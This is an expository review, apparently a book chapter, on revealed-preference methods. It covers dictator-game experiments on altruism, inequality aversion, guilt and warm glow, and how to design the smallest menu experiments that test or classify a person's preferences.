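| The smaller of the two amounts | 20, 20 | 15, 15 | 10, 10 |

A dictator who wants the largest total payoff keeps everything when giving the other player $1 costs $2, just as a selfish dictator does, but gives everything away when it costs 50 cents.

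Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, used this method with 76 students at Berkeley. Each student made 50 choices by clicking on a graph of the possible divisions, and a computer picked the budgets at random. The students were anonymous to each other to reduce social pressure. Most students' choices came close to satisfying GARP, and the budgets crossed often enough to make this a demanding test.

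On average, the students gave the other person 19% of the tokens. Twenty (26%) were perfectly selfish, two always maximised the total, and two roughly maximised the smaller amount. The other 52 were in between. Fisman and colleagues estimated a utility function for each student and found that a significant majority cared more about raising the total than about reducing the gap.

In an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, 14% of subjects fitted the rule of maximising the total and 6% fitted the rule of maximising the smaller amount. Each subject faced at most 11 budgets, and so had fewer chances to depart from a simple rule.

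Even a good set of prices can fail to separate some motives. *Revealed social preferences* (Dolgopolov and Freer, 2018) studies *inequality aversion*, which means liking money for oneself and disliking unequal outcomes. It proves that a dictator's choices from ordinary budgets fit inequality aversion exactly when they satisfy GARP and the dictator never takes less than the other person gets. A perfectly selfish dictator meets both conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that someone dislikes inequality.

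These budgets also can't show how an inequality-averse dictator measures inequality. If the choices fit aversion to the gap in dollars, they also fit aversion to unequal percentage shares. Dolgopolov and Freer show that choices in the *ultimatum game* can separate the two. In this game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player accepts $2 when the proposer gets $6, but rejects $6 when the proposer gets $12. The rejected offer gave this player more money and a larger share (a third instead of a quarter), so someone who measured inequality by shares would have accepted it. Someone who measured it by the dollar gap could have rejected it, because the gap grew from $4 to $6.

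### Letting people take

In most dictator games, the least generous choice is to give nothing. In 2007, John List tested what happens when dictators can also take money. In his basic version, dictators could give the other person up to $5, and about 70% gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the other person, only about 35% gave anything, and the average gift fell from about $1.33 to $0.33. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect in 2008.

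Someone who gives $2 because they care how much money the other person has should still do so when taking $1 becomes possible. Cox, in *Rational Choice and Moral Monotonicity*, works out which theories can survive these results, and distinguishes two:

- *Convex preferences.* The dictator has a favourite division, and likes other divisions less the further they are from it. Letting people take $1 should then affect only those who gave nothing, some of whom may have wanted to take money all along. Everyone else should give the same amount as before.
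- *Contraction consistency.* If a dictator chooses an option from a long menu, they also choose it from any shorter menu that contains it. This allows someone who gave $2 to switch to taking $1, but not to giving nothing. The proportion of people who choose any amount other than taking $1 therefore can't rise.

The results contradict the first theory, which covers standard models of inequality aversion and altruism, but almost entirely fit the second. A ranking can therefore still explain them, though it may be strange. A dictator who switched from giving $2 to taking $1 would have to prefer taking $1 to giving $2, and giving $2 to giving nothing.

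Cox and colleagues designed another experiment to test contraction consistency more directly. In one set of treatments, the dictator and the other person had 30 units of money between them:

| Treatment | Starting amounts (dictator, other) | What the dictator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give | 23, 7 | give up to 8 |
| Take | 15, 15 | take up to 8 |
| Symmetric | 15, 15 | give or take up to 8 |

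The first two treatments allow the same final divisions, so a dictator who cares only about final amounts should choose the same one in both. The results contradicted contraction consistency and every theory in which only the final amounts matter.

Cox and colleagues explain the results with a *moral reference point*, a pair of amounts that the dictator treats as a baseline for what each person can expect. The other person's baseline is what they get if the dictator takes as much as possible, which is 7 in all three treatments. The dictator's baseline is halfway between their starting amount and what they have left if the other person gets as much as possible:

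- Give: ½(23 + 15) = 19
- Take: ½(15 + 15) = 15
- Symmetric: ½(15 + 7) = 11

The *moral monotonicity* axiom replaces contraction consistency. It applies when one menu contains the other and only one person's baseline differs between them. If that person's baseline is higher on the smaller menu, they should get at least as much there as on the larger menu, and if it is lower, they should get no more. Dictators should therefore keep at least as much in Give as in Take. If the baselines are the same on both menus, the axiom reduces to contraction consistency.

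The results were in the predicted direction. Each extra unit in the dictator's baseline lowered transfers by about 0.06 to 0.10 units, a small effect that comes to less than one unit even between Symmetric and Give. The other person's baseline mattered more. If dictators cared only about final amounts, raising it by one unit should have lowered transfers by a full unit, but it lowered them by only about 0.3 to 0.5. Cox and colleagues avoid the emptiness problem because anyone can calculate the reference points from the menu and the starting amounts before the dictator chooses.

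Removing options that people weren't choosing can also change what they do. In another experiment that Cox describes, pairs of players decided how much money to hold in a shared account. The experimenters raised the minimum but kept it low enough to allow the players' earlier choices. With expectations about the other player held constant, players put in about 0.77 units more for each one-unit rise in the minimum.

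Social norms are another possible explanation for the results of games that allow taking. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found that people consider giving nothing far less appropriate in the standard dictator game than in a game where the dictator could have taken money. Taking an apple likewise looks better when there are two than when there is only one.

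The preferences that Fisman and colleagues estimated may therefore describe how people respond to the price of giving without predicting what they would do if they could also take. An observer who needs that prediction has to offer some menus with an option to take.

### Leaving the game

Another way to test a motive for giving is to let people avoid the decision, as Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber did in a 2012 experiment. People could play a dictator game with $10, or leave with $10 while the other person got nothing. The experimenters then raised the amount in the game in steps from $10.50 to $20, but kept the payment for leaving at $10.

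Suppose someone can either play a game in which they divide $12 with another person, or leave with $10. Someone who cares only about their own money should play and keep all $12. An altruist could keep $11 and give $1, which is better for both people than leaving. Yet Cox reports that many people left with $10 when they could have played and kept more. They may have been paying to avoid having to say no.

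Moral reference points can also explain this. In Cox's model, the dictator's baseline is $5 if they play and $0 if they leave. If people value only what they get above the baseline, playing and keeping all $12 counts as a gain of $7, while leaving with $10 counts as a gain of $10. Krupka and Weber's results support a similar explanation, because people rated leaving as much less inappropriate than playing and keeping everything.

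But someone may avoid a charity collector because they dislike deciding when they don't know how much good a donation would do, and not out of guilt or embarrassment. Chakraborty and Henkel (2024), in *Interpersonal Uncertainty as the Origin of Differences in Moral Behavior*, point out that people are often unsure how much their actions benefit someone else. They reproduced avoidance and several other familiar patterns in ordinary social decisions, then found almost identical patterns in non-social decisions that involved only the corresponding uncertainty. An observer who sees a person avoid requests to give should therefore check whether the same person avoids uncertain decisions that affect nobody else.

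### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people use ignorance as an excuse. In their 2007 experiment, dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, they knew that the other person would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5. About three quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictators didn't know which option was better for the other person. It was equally likely that the $6 option gave the other person $1 and the $5 option gave them $5, or the other way round. The dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, and nearly half chose not to. When the amounts were in fact the same as in the basic version, fewer than four in ten dictators took the equal split.

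Someone who would give up $1 to help the other person has good reason to click, because they can then take the $6 if the two people's interests coincide and choose the equal split if they don't. A person who shares when they know the facts but avoids learning them seems to want to avoid *knowingly* causing harm. Alternatively, they may not have bothered to click. To test this, an observer could run a version in which staying ignorant also takes a click.

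Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*. Participants were more generous when they received information about the consequences of their choices than when they could avoid it. More guilt-prone participants responded more to the information.

In one version of their experiment, strangers could see the choices, to test whether people were worried about what others would think. This had a negligible effect, which suggests that guilt mattered more than shame in this setting, but people might care more about being seen by friends or colleagues. A later section covers agents who choose with their reputation in mind.

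### Choosing a menu for later

Besides changing the menu and watching what the agent takes from it, the observer can let the agent choose between menus. The agent knows that it will later choose one option from the menu it picks. If it cares only about what it ends up with, and knows what it will choose, a menu is worth exactly as much to it as the best option on that menu, so adding options it won't take makes no difference.

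In 1979 David Kreps studied agents that like to keep their options open. His main axiom is that a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains:

if A contains B, then A ≿ B,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". A second axiom requires that if adding B to A doesn't help, adding B to A together with any other options doesn't help either.

Kreps interprets a strict preference for the larger menu as uncertainty about future tastes. Suppose someone booking dinner thinks they are equally likely to be in the mood for fish or steak. The right dish is worth 10 to them and the wrong one 4. A restaurant that serves only one is worth 7 on average, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. The observer can infer that the diner is unsure, but can't tell how likely each mood is. As with Carla's bets on rain, a less likely mood that matters more would produce the same preferences over menus.

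Other people would rather have fewer options. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained this by temptation. Their key axiom, *set betweenness*, is that combining two menus never produces something better than both or worse than both:

if A ≿ B, then A ≿ A ∪ B ≿ B,

where A ∪ B is the menu with all the options from both. Together with some more standard axioms, this implies that the agent values a menu at

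(the largest u(x) + v(x) on the menu) − (the largest v(y) on the menu),

where u is how good the agent thinks an option is when it isn't tempted, and v is how tempting the option is.

For example, let salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and let cake have u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 10 and a menu with only cake is worth 6. If both are available, the agent eats the salad, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. An observer who saw only the meals would see the agent eat salad whether or not cake was on the menu, and would miss this loss. The agent reveals it by choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve cake.

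### Wanting the freedom to be selfish

*Warm glow* is economists' name for the pleasure of giving itself, apart from any good the gift does. Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, start from the idea that people feel it only when they give freely. A donor who enjoys giving should therefore want to have a selfish option available, even if they don't plan to take it. They show that under certain axioms, the donor values a menu at the highest value on it of

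U(x, the most the donor could have kept − what the donor keeps under x).

The donor's utility U depends on the division x and on how much money the donor gives up by choosing it. If giving up more makes the same division more satisfying, the donor feels a warm glow.

Suppose that "share" means $6 for the donor and $4 for someone else, and "keep" means $10 for the donor and nothing for the other person. Consider three people:

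- An altruist values each dollar for the other person at 1.5 times a dollar of their own.
- A warm-glow giver does the same, but also gets 0.5 for every dollar they could have kept and didn't.
- A reluctant giver cares only about their own money, but loses 5 to guilt if they keep everything when they could have shared.

| | Choice from {share, keep} | Value of {share} | Value of {keep} | Value of {share, keep} |
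| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | share | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Warm-glow giver | share | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Reluctant giver | share | 6 | 10 | 6 |

All three types share when they can either share or keep, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. An observer can tell them apart by offering two choices between menus. Only the warm-glow giver strictly prefers {share, keep} to {share}, and only the reluctant giver prefers {keep} to {share, keep}.

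These differences also matter for policy. Evren and Minardi consider a tax that replaces voluntary gifts and leaves everyone with the same amount of money as before. The altruist doesn't mind because the outcome is the same. The warm-glow giver is worse off because they no longer give freely. The reluctant giver may be better off, because paying a tax could be less unpleasant than giving out of guilt.

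Someone who prefers the larger menu may feel a warm glow, or they may be one of Kreps's uncertain agents, who don't yet know whether they will feel generous. The observer should therefore also watch what people later choose from the menu, because an uncertain agent would sometimes take the selfish option, while the warm-glow giver in the table never would.

The observer can also add a third option, such as $8 for the donor and $2 for the other person. In Evren and Minardi's theory, the strength of the warm glow depends only on the chosen option and the most selfish one, so the new option should make no difference to a donor who still shares $4.

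A preference for the smaller menu is also ambiguous unless the observer looks at which option the agent wants to remove. Someone who prefers {share} to {share, keep} may want to avoid the temptation to be selfish, while someone who prefers {keep} to {share, keep} may want to avoid guilt about not sharing. Both preferences satisfy set betweenness.

*Impure motivations in social preferences* (Hashidate, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) tested these ideas in France and Japan. Participants chose between menus of ways to divide money between themselves and another participant. In their model, negative motives such as guilt lead people to prefer smaller menus, while positive ones such as pride lead them to prefer larger menus. The experimenters also varied how public the later choice from the menu would be, to separate concern for self-image from concern about what others think.

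Both kinds of motive had an important effect on choices in both countries, and the negative ones seemed stronger. When a participant has both kinds, the motives may partly cancel out. A person whose pride and guilt are equally strong could be indifferent between the menus and look like a pure altruist.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, raise a more general problem with using choices between menus to measure what makes people better off. If people's preferences depend on which options are available, their preferences between menus also depend on which menus are available. The reluctant giver would be happiest if someone else removed the option to share. But choosing {keep} over {share, keep} is also a way of refusing to share, and may bring the same guilt. If the reluctant giver takes the larger menu to avoid that guilt and then shares, an observer could easily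 mistake them for an altruist.

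## Which menus are enough to classify an agent

An observer who offers an agent every pair of options learns the agent's whole ranking. With ten options this takes 45 choices, but the observer often wants to know something much simpler. A firm about to launch a product may only need to know how many people would like it best. In New York City's high school match, students list only their top 12 of the hundreds of schools available. If every agent has a fixed ranking without ties and always chooses by it, the observer can work out in advance which menus are enough to classify an agent.

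### Testing a theory and sorting people within it

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, describe what the observer wants to learn as a *type space*, which assigns every possible ranking to exactly one type. If the observer wants to know which of three options an agent likes best, there are three types: {abc, acb}, {bac, bca} and {cab, cba}, where abc means a first, then b, then c.

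In *Which Experiments Test a Model?*, Healy and Leo (2025) use *model* to mean a theory that allows some rankings and excludes others. The model may also divide the allowed rankings into types. *Testing* a model means finding out whether it allows the agent's ranking. *Classifying* an agent means assuming that the model is right and finding out the agent's type.

A well-known experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury classifies people without testing the model behind it. Subjects make ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the riskier one becomes more attractive from row to row. The model, constant relative risk aversion, uses a single number to describe how much someone dislikes risk. A person who fits it switches from the safer gamble to the riskier one at most once, and the row where they switch shows what range their number is in. But someone who doesn't fit the model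 may also switch once, and the observer will give them a number that doesn't describe them. Some subjects switch back and forth, which contradicts the model. Researchers often drop these subjects or design the experiment so that people can switch only once.

### A map of rankings

Healy and Leo's method starts with a graph of all possible rankings of the options. Two rankings are *neighbours*, joined by an edge, if swapping two adjacent options turns one into the other. With three options, the six rankings form a ring. Each edge's label lists the menus from which agents with those two rankings would choose differently.

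| Neighbours | Options they swap | Menus on the edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| abc and acb | b and c, at the bottom | {b,c} |
| acb and cab | a and c, at the top | {a,c}, {a,b,c} |
| cab and cba | a and b, at the bottom | {a,b} |
| cba and bca | b and c, at the top | {b,c}, {a,b,c} |
| bca and bac | a and c, at the bottom | {a,c} |
| bac and abc | a and b, at the top | {a,b}, {a,b,c} |

A menu is on an edge if it contains both of the swapped options and nothing that the two neighbours rank above them. For instance, an observer can't use the menu {a,b,c} to distinguish abc from acb, because both agents would take a.

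An edge is a *border* if the rankings at its two ends belong to different types. Healy and Leo prove that an experiment reveals every agent's type if and only if it includes at least one menu from every border. To test a model, the observer sorts rankings into two types, those the model allows and those it excludes.

The experiment has to include a menu from every border, since otherwise two neighbouring rankings of different types would lead to all the same choices. This is also enough to tell apart rankings of different types that are far from each other on the map. To see why, suppose that two such rankings lead to the same choices. We can turn one into the other by repeatedly swapping two adjacent options that the two rankings order differently. Both rankings put the agent's pick from each menu above everything else on that menu, so none of these swaps changes any pick. But the type must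 change at some swap. The rankings just before and after that swap are neighbours on a border, and they lead to the same choices, so the experiment can't have included a menu from that border.

### Two tests with eggs and bacon

In 1951 Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart asked people to rank plates of eggs and bacon. Healy and Leo use similar plates to show how the method works.

Suppose that plate a has 3 eggs and 3 pieces of bacon, b has 1 egg and 2 pieces, and c has 2 eggs and 1 piece. *Monotonicity*, the assumption that more is better, requires the agent to rank a first. It allows the rankings abc and acb, so the borders between allowed and excluded rankings are the edge between acb and cab and the edge between abc and bac. The menu {a,b,c} separates the rankings on both edges. Without that menu, the observer needs {a,c} for the first edge and {a,b} for the second. An experiment therefore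 tests monotonicity if and only if it includes {a,b,c} or both {a,b} and {a,c}.

Now suppose a has 2 eggs and 2 pieces of bacon, b has 3 eggs and 1 piece, and c has 1 egg and 3 pieces, so a is halfway between the other two. *Convexity*, the assumption that a mixture is never worse than both of the things it mixes, requires that the agent doesn't rank a last. The borders are now between cab and cba, which only {a,b} distinguishes, and between bca and bac, which only {a,c} distinguishes. The observer therefore needs both pairs, and an agent violates convexity if it rejects a both times. Offering all three plates at once doesn't help, because an agent that takes b may rank a second or third.

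This is the assumption about mixtures that an observer could not check from any number of Ben's purchases of bread and milk. An observer who can set the menus can use two choices to check it for any three plates.

The same two pairs that test convexity also reveal the favourite plate of any agent that satisfies it. An agent that takes a both times likes a best. If it takes b over a but a over c, its ranking is bac, and if it takes c over a but a over b, its ranking is cab. An observer who assumes convexity and wants only the favourite can offer {a,b,c} instead. But an agent with the ranking bca would then take b, and the observer would wrongly treat it as convex.

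### Finding the smallest experiment

With three options there are only 15 possible experiments, so the observer could check them all. With six options there are more than 144 quadrillion. Healy and Leo's theorem turns the search into a *set-cover problem*, in which one has a list of things to cover and looks for the smallest collection of sets that covers them all. Here the things to cover are borders, and each menu covers the borders it is on. For an observer who wants to test convexity and find the favourite plate, there are four borders:

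| Border | {a,b,c} | {a,b} | {a,c} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc and bac | covers | covers | |
| bac and bca | | | covers |
| acb and cab | covers | | covers |
| cab and cba | | covers | |

Only {a,c} covers the second border and only {a,b} covers the fourth. Together they also cover the other two, so {a,b,c} is unnecessary.

For larger problems, a computer gives each menu a 1 if the experiment includes it and a 0 if not, and minimises the total weight of the included menus while covering every border at least once. The observer can weight every menu equally, or give more weight to menus that are expensive to offer or that intrude on the agent's privacy. This is a set-cover problem, which is hard to solve in general, and the number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of options. Healy and Leo's program took about two minutes on a laptop to find the smallest experiments for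 classifying agents into seven types with ten options.

The method guarantees a conclusive answer, which tests of purchases usually can't do. Suppose that a, b and c are gambles, and d is a lottery that gives the agent a chance of playing each of them. An agent that maximises expected utility can't rank d first or last, because the value of d is a weighted average of the other three. An observer who happened to have choices from {a,d}, {a,b} and {b,c} would catch some violations. An agent with the ranking dabc would choose d, a and b, which shows that it likes d best. But an agent with the ranking abcd would choose a, a and b, and the observer couldn't tell it from an agent with the ranking abdc, which is consistent with expected utility.

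The smallest conclusive test offers d against each of the other three gambles. An agent that maximises expected utility takes d once or twice, and an agent that violates the theory on these options takes it all three times or never. The test covers only these four gambles, so an agent could pass it and still violate expected utility on others.

### Ruling out some rankings in advance

An observer who rules out some rankings often needs far fewer menus. To find these menus, the observer deletes the excluded rankings from the map. This may cut the map into pieces, so Healy and Leo add new edges. Two remaining rankings count as neighbours if no other remaining ranking lies between them. A ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other.

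For example, suppose everyone either loves or hates a, so nobody ranks it second. This excludes bac and cab. The remaining rankings form two separate pieces: abc and acb, where a comes first, and bca and cba, where it comes last. The new edges join abc to bca, and acb to cba. All the menus that contain a and something else are on both new edges, so a single choice from {a,b} is enough to tell whether an agent loves or hates a. If the assumption is wrong, this choice won't reveal the mistake. An agent with the ranking bac would take b, and the observer would conclude that it hates a.

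Healy and Leo give a more dramatic example with nine options and nine randomly generated rankings, divided into three types:

- dcafiehbg, cdgeiafhb and ecigbhafd
- gaifbdceh, gdhafcieb and acdbeihgf
- bfaehdigc, dhbegcfai and gfdbichae

The smallest experiment that classifies these agents is the single menu {a,b,c}. Agents of the first type take c, those of the second type take a, and those of the third type take b. A program found this menu in about three seconds, although few people would spot it. But nine options have 362,880 possible rankings, and an observer who also wants to test whether the agent has one of these nine rankings needs 24 menus. Offering all 36 pairs would reveal the agent's full ranking.

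The same reasoning helps explain why economists so often use a *multiple price list*, a series of choices between a fixed option and rising sums of money. Suppose an observer wants to know how a cheeseburger compares with ten sums, and assumes that everyone prefers more money to less. The burger can rank above all the sums, below only the largest, below the largest two, and so on, which gives a line of 11 possible rankings with ten borders between them. A menu with the burger and several sums shows only whether the agent prefers the burger to the largest sum, because nobody would take a smaller one. Each menu therefore covers one border, and the observer needs ten menus. An observer who can choose each menu after seeing the last answer needs at most four, as the next section explains.

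Price lists are not always the best choice. Suppose that an observer only wants to know whether someone thinks the probability of rain is below 40%, between 40% and 60%, or above 60%. Healy and Leo show that one menu is enough if it offers three ways to win $10:

- if it rains,
- if it stays dry,
- with a 60% chance, whatever the weather.

Someone who cares only about their chance of winning can't rank the 60% gamble last, because rain and dry weather can't both be more than 60% likely. Excluding the two rankings that put it last leaves only borders that this menu covers.

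But the person may care about more than their chance of winning. Carla, from the earlier example, thinks rain has a probability of 1/2 but values a dollar twice as much when it rains. On the scale used before, $10 if it rains is worth 10 to her, $10 if it stays dry is worth 5, and the 60% gamble is worth 0.6 × (10 + 5) = 9. She takes the bet on rain, and the observer wrongly concludes that she thinks rain is more than 60% likely. No menu made up of these three options could reveal the mistake, because her ranking of them fits the observer's assumptions.

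### Describing groups by their choices

Small experiments can also show what distinguishes groups that a computer has found in data. Healy and Leo used data from 1972 on how 42 people ranked seven breakfast items. A clustering algorithm divided the people into two groups by how similar their rankings were, and picked a typical ranking for each group. Blueberry muffins come second in the first group's typical ranking and last in the second group's. But a person's taste for muffins doesn't reliably show which group they belong to, because one of the rankings in the second group puts muffins first.

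The smallest experiment that separates the groups offers three pairs: coffee cake or buttered toast, jelly donut or blueberry muffin, and toast pop-up or jelly donut. The first pair alone almost separates them, since everyone who preferred coffee cake was in the first group and all but one of the people who preferred buttered toast were in the second. So "coffee cake people" and "buttered toast people" are good descriptions of the groups.

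These menus may not work as well for newcomers. Seven items can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but Healy and Leo considered only the rankings that the 42 people had. Many newcomers will probably have a different ranking, and the experiment might put them in the group whose typical ranking is less like their own.

### Learning a type and nothing else

So far, the observer has been free to learn more than it needs. But people may want to keep some of their preferences private, and European data protection law requires organisations to process only the personal data necessary for their purpose. An observer could promise to ignore any extra information, but people may not trust the promise.

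Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, asks which types an observer can learn without learning anything more. This requires any two agents of the same type to make identical choices throughout the experiment. On the map, the menus must cover every border and no other edge.

With three options, the map is a hexagon. Each pair of options changes places on two opposite edges, once at the top of the ranking and once at the bottom. Kumar shows that the borders must satisfy two conditions:

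1. If swapping two options at the bottom crosses a border, swapping them at the top must cross one too. Only {b,c} distinguishes abc from acb, for example, and it also distinguishes bca from cba.
2. If swapping two options at the top crosses a border but swapping them at the bottom doesn't, every swap at the top must cross a border. The observer can't offer the two options alone, because that would also distinguish the rankings where they are at the bottom. This leaves {a,b,c}, which distinguishes any two agents with different favourites.

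Each type must also be connected, meaning that one can get from any ranking in it to any other by moving between neighbours within the type. This rules out a type that contains only abc and cba.

Neither of the egg-and-bacon tests meets these conditions. Monotonicity depends only on whether the agent ranks a first. Its borders include the top swaps of a with b and of a with c, but not the bottom swaps, so the second condition requires the top swap of b and c to be a border too, and it isn't. The observer therefore can't avoid learning something about how agents that don't rank a first compare b with c. Convexity fails the first condition because its only borders are bottom swaps.

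An observer can therefore learn which of three options is the agent's favourite, but can't learn only whether a is the favourite. Azrieli and colleagues point out that less detailed information is not always easier to get. The six rankings can be grouped into types in 203 ways. An observer can learn the agent's type and nothing more in only 15 of them, as we can check by going through the possible menus. One of the 15 puts every ranking in the same type, so there is nothing to learn.

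### Four or more options

With four options, the map has 24 rankings, and its faces are squares as well as hexagons. A square appears when two swaps involve separate pairs of options. For example, starting from abcd, we can swap a with b, c with d, or both, so the square's corners are abcd, bacd, badc and abdc. Kumar's condition requires that opposite edges of a square are either both borders or both not borders. In this example, whether a menu reveals the order of c and d at the bottom doesn't depend on the order of a and b at the top.

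So an observer with a fixed set of menus can't learn the ranking of c and d for only the agents who prefer a to b. To do that, the observer can wait for each agent's choice from {a,b} before deciding whether to offer {c,d}.

On a hexagon, three options in consecutive positions change places while the rest stay put. The first condition for three options still applies, but "top" and "bottom" now refer to these three positions. The second condition needs to be stronger, because several menus may produce the same border. Suppose that a, b and c change places above d, and that swapping a and b crosses a border when they are above c but not when they are below it. The experiment must then include {a,b,c} or {a,b,c,d}. If it includes {a,b,c}, the same pattern also appears on the hexagon where d is above the other three. If the pattern doesn't appear there, the observer has to offer {a,b,c,d}, so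 every swap of an agent's top two options must cross a border.

In general, the observer looks for hexagons where this pattern appears and, for each one, takes the set containing the three options that change places and everything ranked below them. If the pattern doesn't appear for the same three options with fewer options below them, this set must be one of the menus. Every edge that this menu covers must then be a border. Kumar proves that an observer can exactly learn a type space if and only if its types are connected and its borders satisfy these conditions on squares and hexagons.

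The conditions also determine which menus the observer needs. The experiment must include each menu that a hexagon forces in this way, plus the pair of options that swap at each border between rankings that differ only in the order of their two lowest options. Suppose an observer wants to learn the full ranking of a, b and c, but doesn't need to know how agents who rank a first order b and c. Every edge of the hexagon is then a border except the one between abc and acb. The swaps of the two lowest options force {a,b} and {a,c}, and the missing border forces {a,b,c}.

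Azrieli and colleagues had already proved that only one such experiment has no unnecessary menus. Kumar shows how to construct it, and proves that every other experiment that reveals exactly the same types includes all the menus in this one. It is therefore the cheapest, as long as adding a menu never saves money. An observer who doesn't mind learning more than necessary may have several smallest experiments to choose from, since different menus can cover the same border.

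### Shortlists

Kumar applies these results to an observer who wants an unranked shortlist of products. The agent can also take an outside option, o, such as receiving nothing, and a product is *acceptable* if the agent prefers it to o. The rule for what goes on the shortlist must meet four requirements:

- it includes only acceptable products;
- if it includes a product, it also includes every product that the agent likes better;
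- it includes at least one product if any are acceptable;
- it doesn't depend on the products' names.

Many rules meet these requirements, including "the best two acceptable products" and "the favourite if fewer than five are acceptable, and otherwise all of them". Kumar proves that an observer can learn the shortlist and nothing more under only two of them. One lists the agent's favourite acceptable product, which the observer learns by offering all the products and o together. The other lists every acceptable product, which the observer learns by offering each product paired with o. So an observer can't learn just the best k acceptable products if k is more than 1 but less than the total number of products.

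To see why, suppose there are three products and the observer wants to learn which two an agent likes best. Agents with the rankings abco and acbo have different shortlists, {a,b} and {a,c}. To tell them apart, the observer needs a menu that contains b and c but not a. But this menu also distinguishes bcao from cbao, which have the same shortlist {b,c}, so the observer learns which of the two products on that shortlist the agent prefers.

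The observer could avoid the problem by asking for more information. To learn the best two acceptable products in order, the observer can offer all the products with o, then repeat the offer with a different product left out each time. The first menu reveals the agent's favourite, and the menu without the favourite reveals what the agent ranks next. On every other menu the agent takes its favourite again, so the observer learns nothing else.

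Another solution is to ask agents to name their best k options without ranking them. Healy and Leo extend their theorem to menus of this kind. A single such question can test convexity, which an agent satisfies if its two favourite plates include the mixed one. Azrieli and colleagues show that the observer can then give the agent one of the named options at random, with equal chances. For menus with a single pick, they prove that the types an observer can learn exactly are the same types that agents can be paid to report truthfully, whatever the agents believe about the odds of a random draw. A later section explains this connection.

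### Ties, mistakes and changing preferences

All these results assume that each agent has one strict ranking and always follows it, which is probably not true of many people. Ties were common in Gerasimou's gift card experiment, and if someone has to pick one of two options they like equally, the type they are assigned may depend on an arbitrary pick. Healy and Leo leave ties for future work.

A small experiment also gives the observer little chance to notice mistakes. Suppose an agent ranks the mixed plate last, but picks the wrong plate from any pair one time in ten. It passes the convexity test if it makes a mistake on either pair, which happens 19% of the time. If the observer offers each pair three times and uses the majority choice, the chance of passing falls to about 6%, if the mistakes are independent.

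Healy and Leo suggest adding menus that should be redundant. In the monotonicity test, for example, the observer could offer {a,b,c} as well as {a,b} and {a,c}. If the agent takes a from {a,b,c} but b from {a,b}, the two versions of the test give different results, so the agent can't have followed a single fixed ranking. The observer can't tell from this whether the agent made a mistake, changed its mind or, like Sen's dinner guest, cared about what else was on the menu.

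To test whether any ranking fits an agent's choices, an observer has to offer every menu, because the agent might follow a ranking on all the others and depart from it only on the one the observer skipped. With three options, this means offering all four menus. If the observer already knows that the agent has a ranking, the three pairs are enough to find it.

Inconsistent answers are not always mistakes. Healy describes a 2018 experiment, run with Alexander Brown, in which people switched back and forth on a price list more often when each choice appeared on its own screen. He interprets these switches as their true preferences. In a 2023 paper, Healy, Marina Agranov and Kirby Nielsen found that people who randomise in one setting also tend to do so in others. If someone randomises on purpose, the observer can't identify their type from a single ranking and has to estimate how often they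 would choose each option.

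## Choosing the most informative next menu

A fixed experiment has to work for every agent, so most agents face some menus that reveal nothing new about them. An observer who sees each answer before choosing the next menu can skip those. The price list with a cheeseburger and ten sums of money allowed 11 possible rankings, and a fixed experiment needs all ten choices to tell them apart. An observer who starts in the middle of the list and keeps splitting the remaining rankings as evenly as possible has at most six left after the first answer, three after the second, two after the third and one after the fourth.

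Halving the possibilities works well here because the observer has no reason to favour any ranking and wants to know exactly which one is right. Observers who want to know something else, or who can ask only one or two questions, need a more general way to compare menus.

### What an experiment is worth

Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, ask how any reasonable observer should compare experiments, whatever it wants to find out. In their theory, an experiment is a menu plus a description of how much of the choice the observer can see. A search engine, for instance, may see which shop a user picked but not what the user bought there. The observer also has a *prior*, a probability for each preference the agent might have. They propose three principles:

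- *Information monotonicity.* Seeing the same choice in more detail is never worse.
- *Structural invariance.* Two experiments that could establish the same things are worth the same.
- *Identification separability.* The worth of a finding depends only on what it establishes, and not on what the observer would have found if the agent had chosen differently.

Suppose the observer also judges a random draw between experiments by its average value. Payró and Piermont prove that such an observer satisfies the principles exactly when it values an experiment at

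the sum, over all possible answers, of μ(W) × τ(W).

Here W is the set of preferences that would lead to the answer, μ(W) is its prior probability, and τ(W) is how much the observer gains from learning that the agent's preference is in W. The observer can choose τ to suit its purpose, as long as further information never makes the observer worse off on average.

One common choice is τ(W) = −log₂ μ(W), which measures a finding in bits. An answer that had a probability of 1/2 is worth 1 bit, and one that had a probability of 1/4 is worth 2. The value of the experiment is then the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. An observer who is testing a hypothesis can instead set τ to 1 if the answer proves or disproves it and to 0 otherwise. A manager who wants to promote people with preferences like their own would set τ to the expected payoff from the better of promoting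 and not promoting, given the answer.

These observers can disagree about which menu is best. Suppose all six rankings of a, b and c are equally likely:

| Menu | Bits | Chance of settling whether a is best | Chance of settling whether a is worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a,b,c} | 1.585 | 1 | 1/3 |
| {a,b} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {b,c} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The menu of three gives the most bits, because each answer leaves only two possible rankings, while each answer to a pair leaves three. But an observer who only wants to know whether a is worst should offer {a,b}. Half the time the agent takes a, and then a can't be worst. From the menu of three, the agent takes a only a third of the time, and if it takes b or c, a could still be second or worst.

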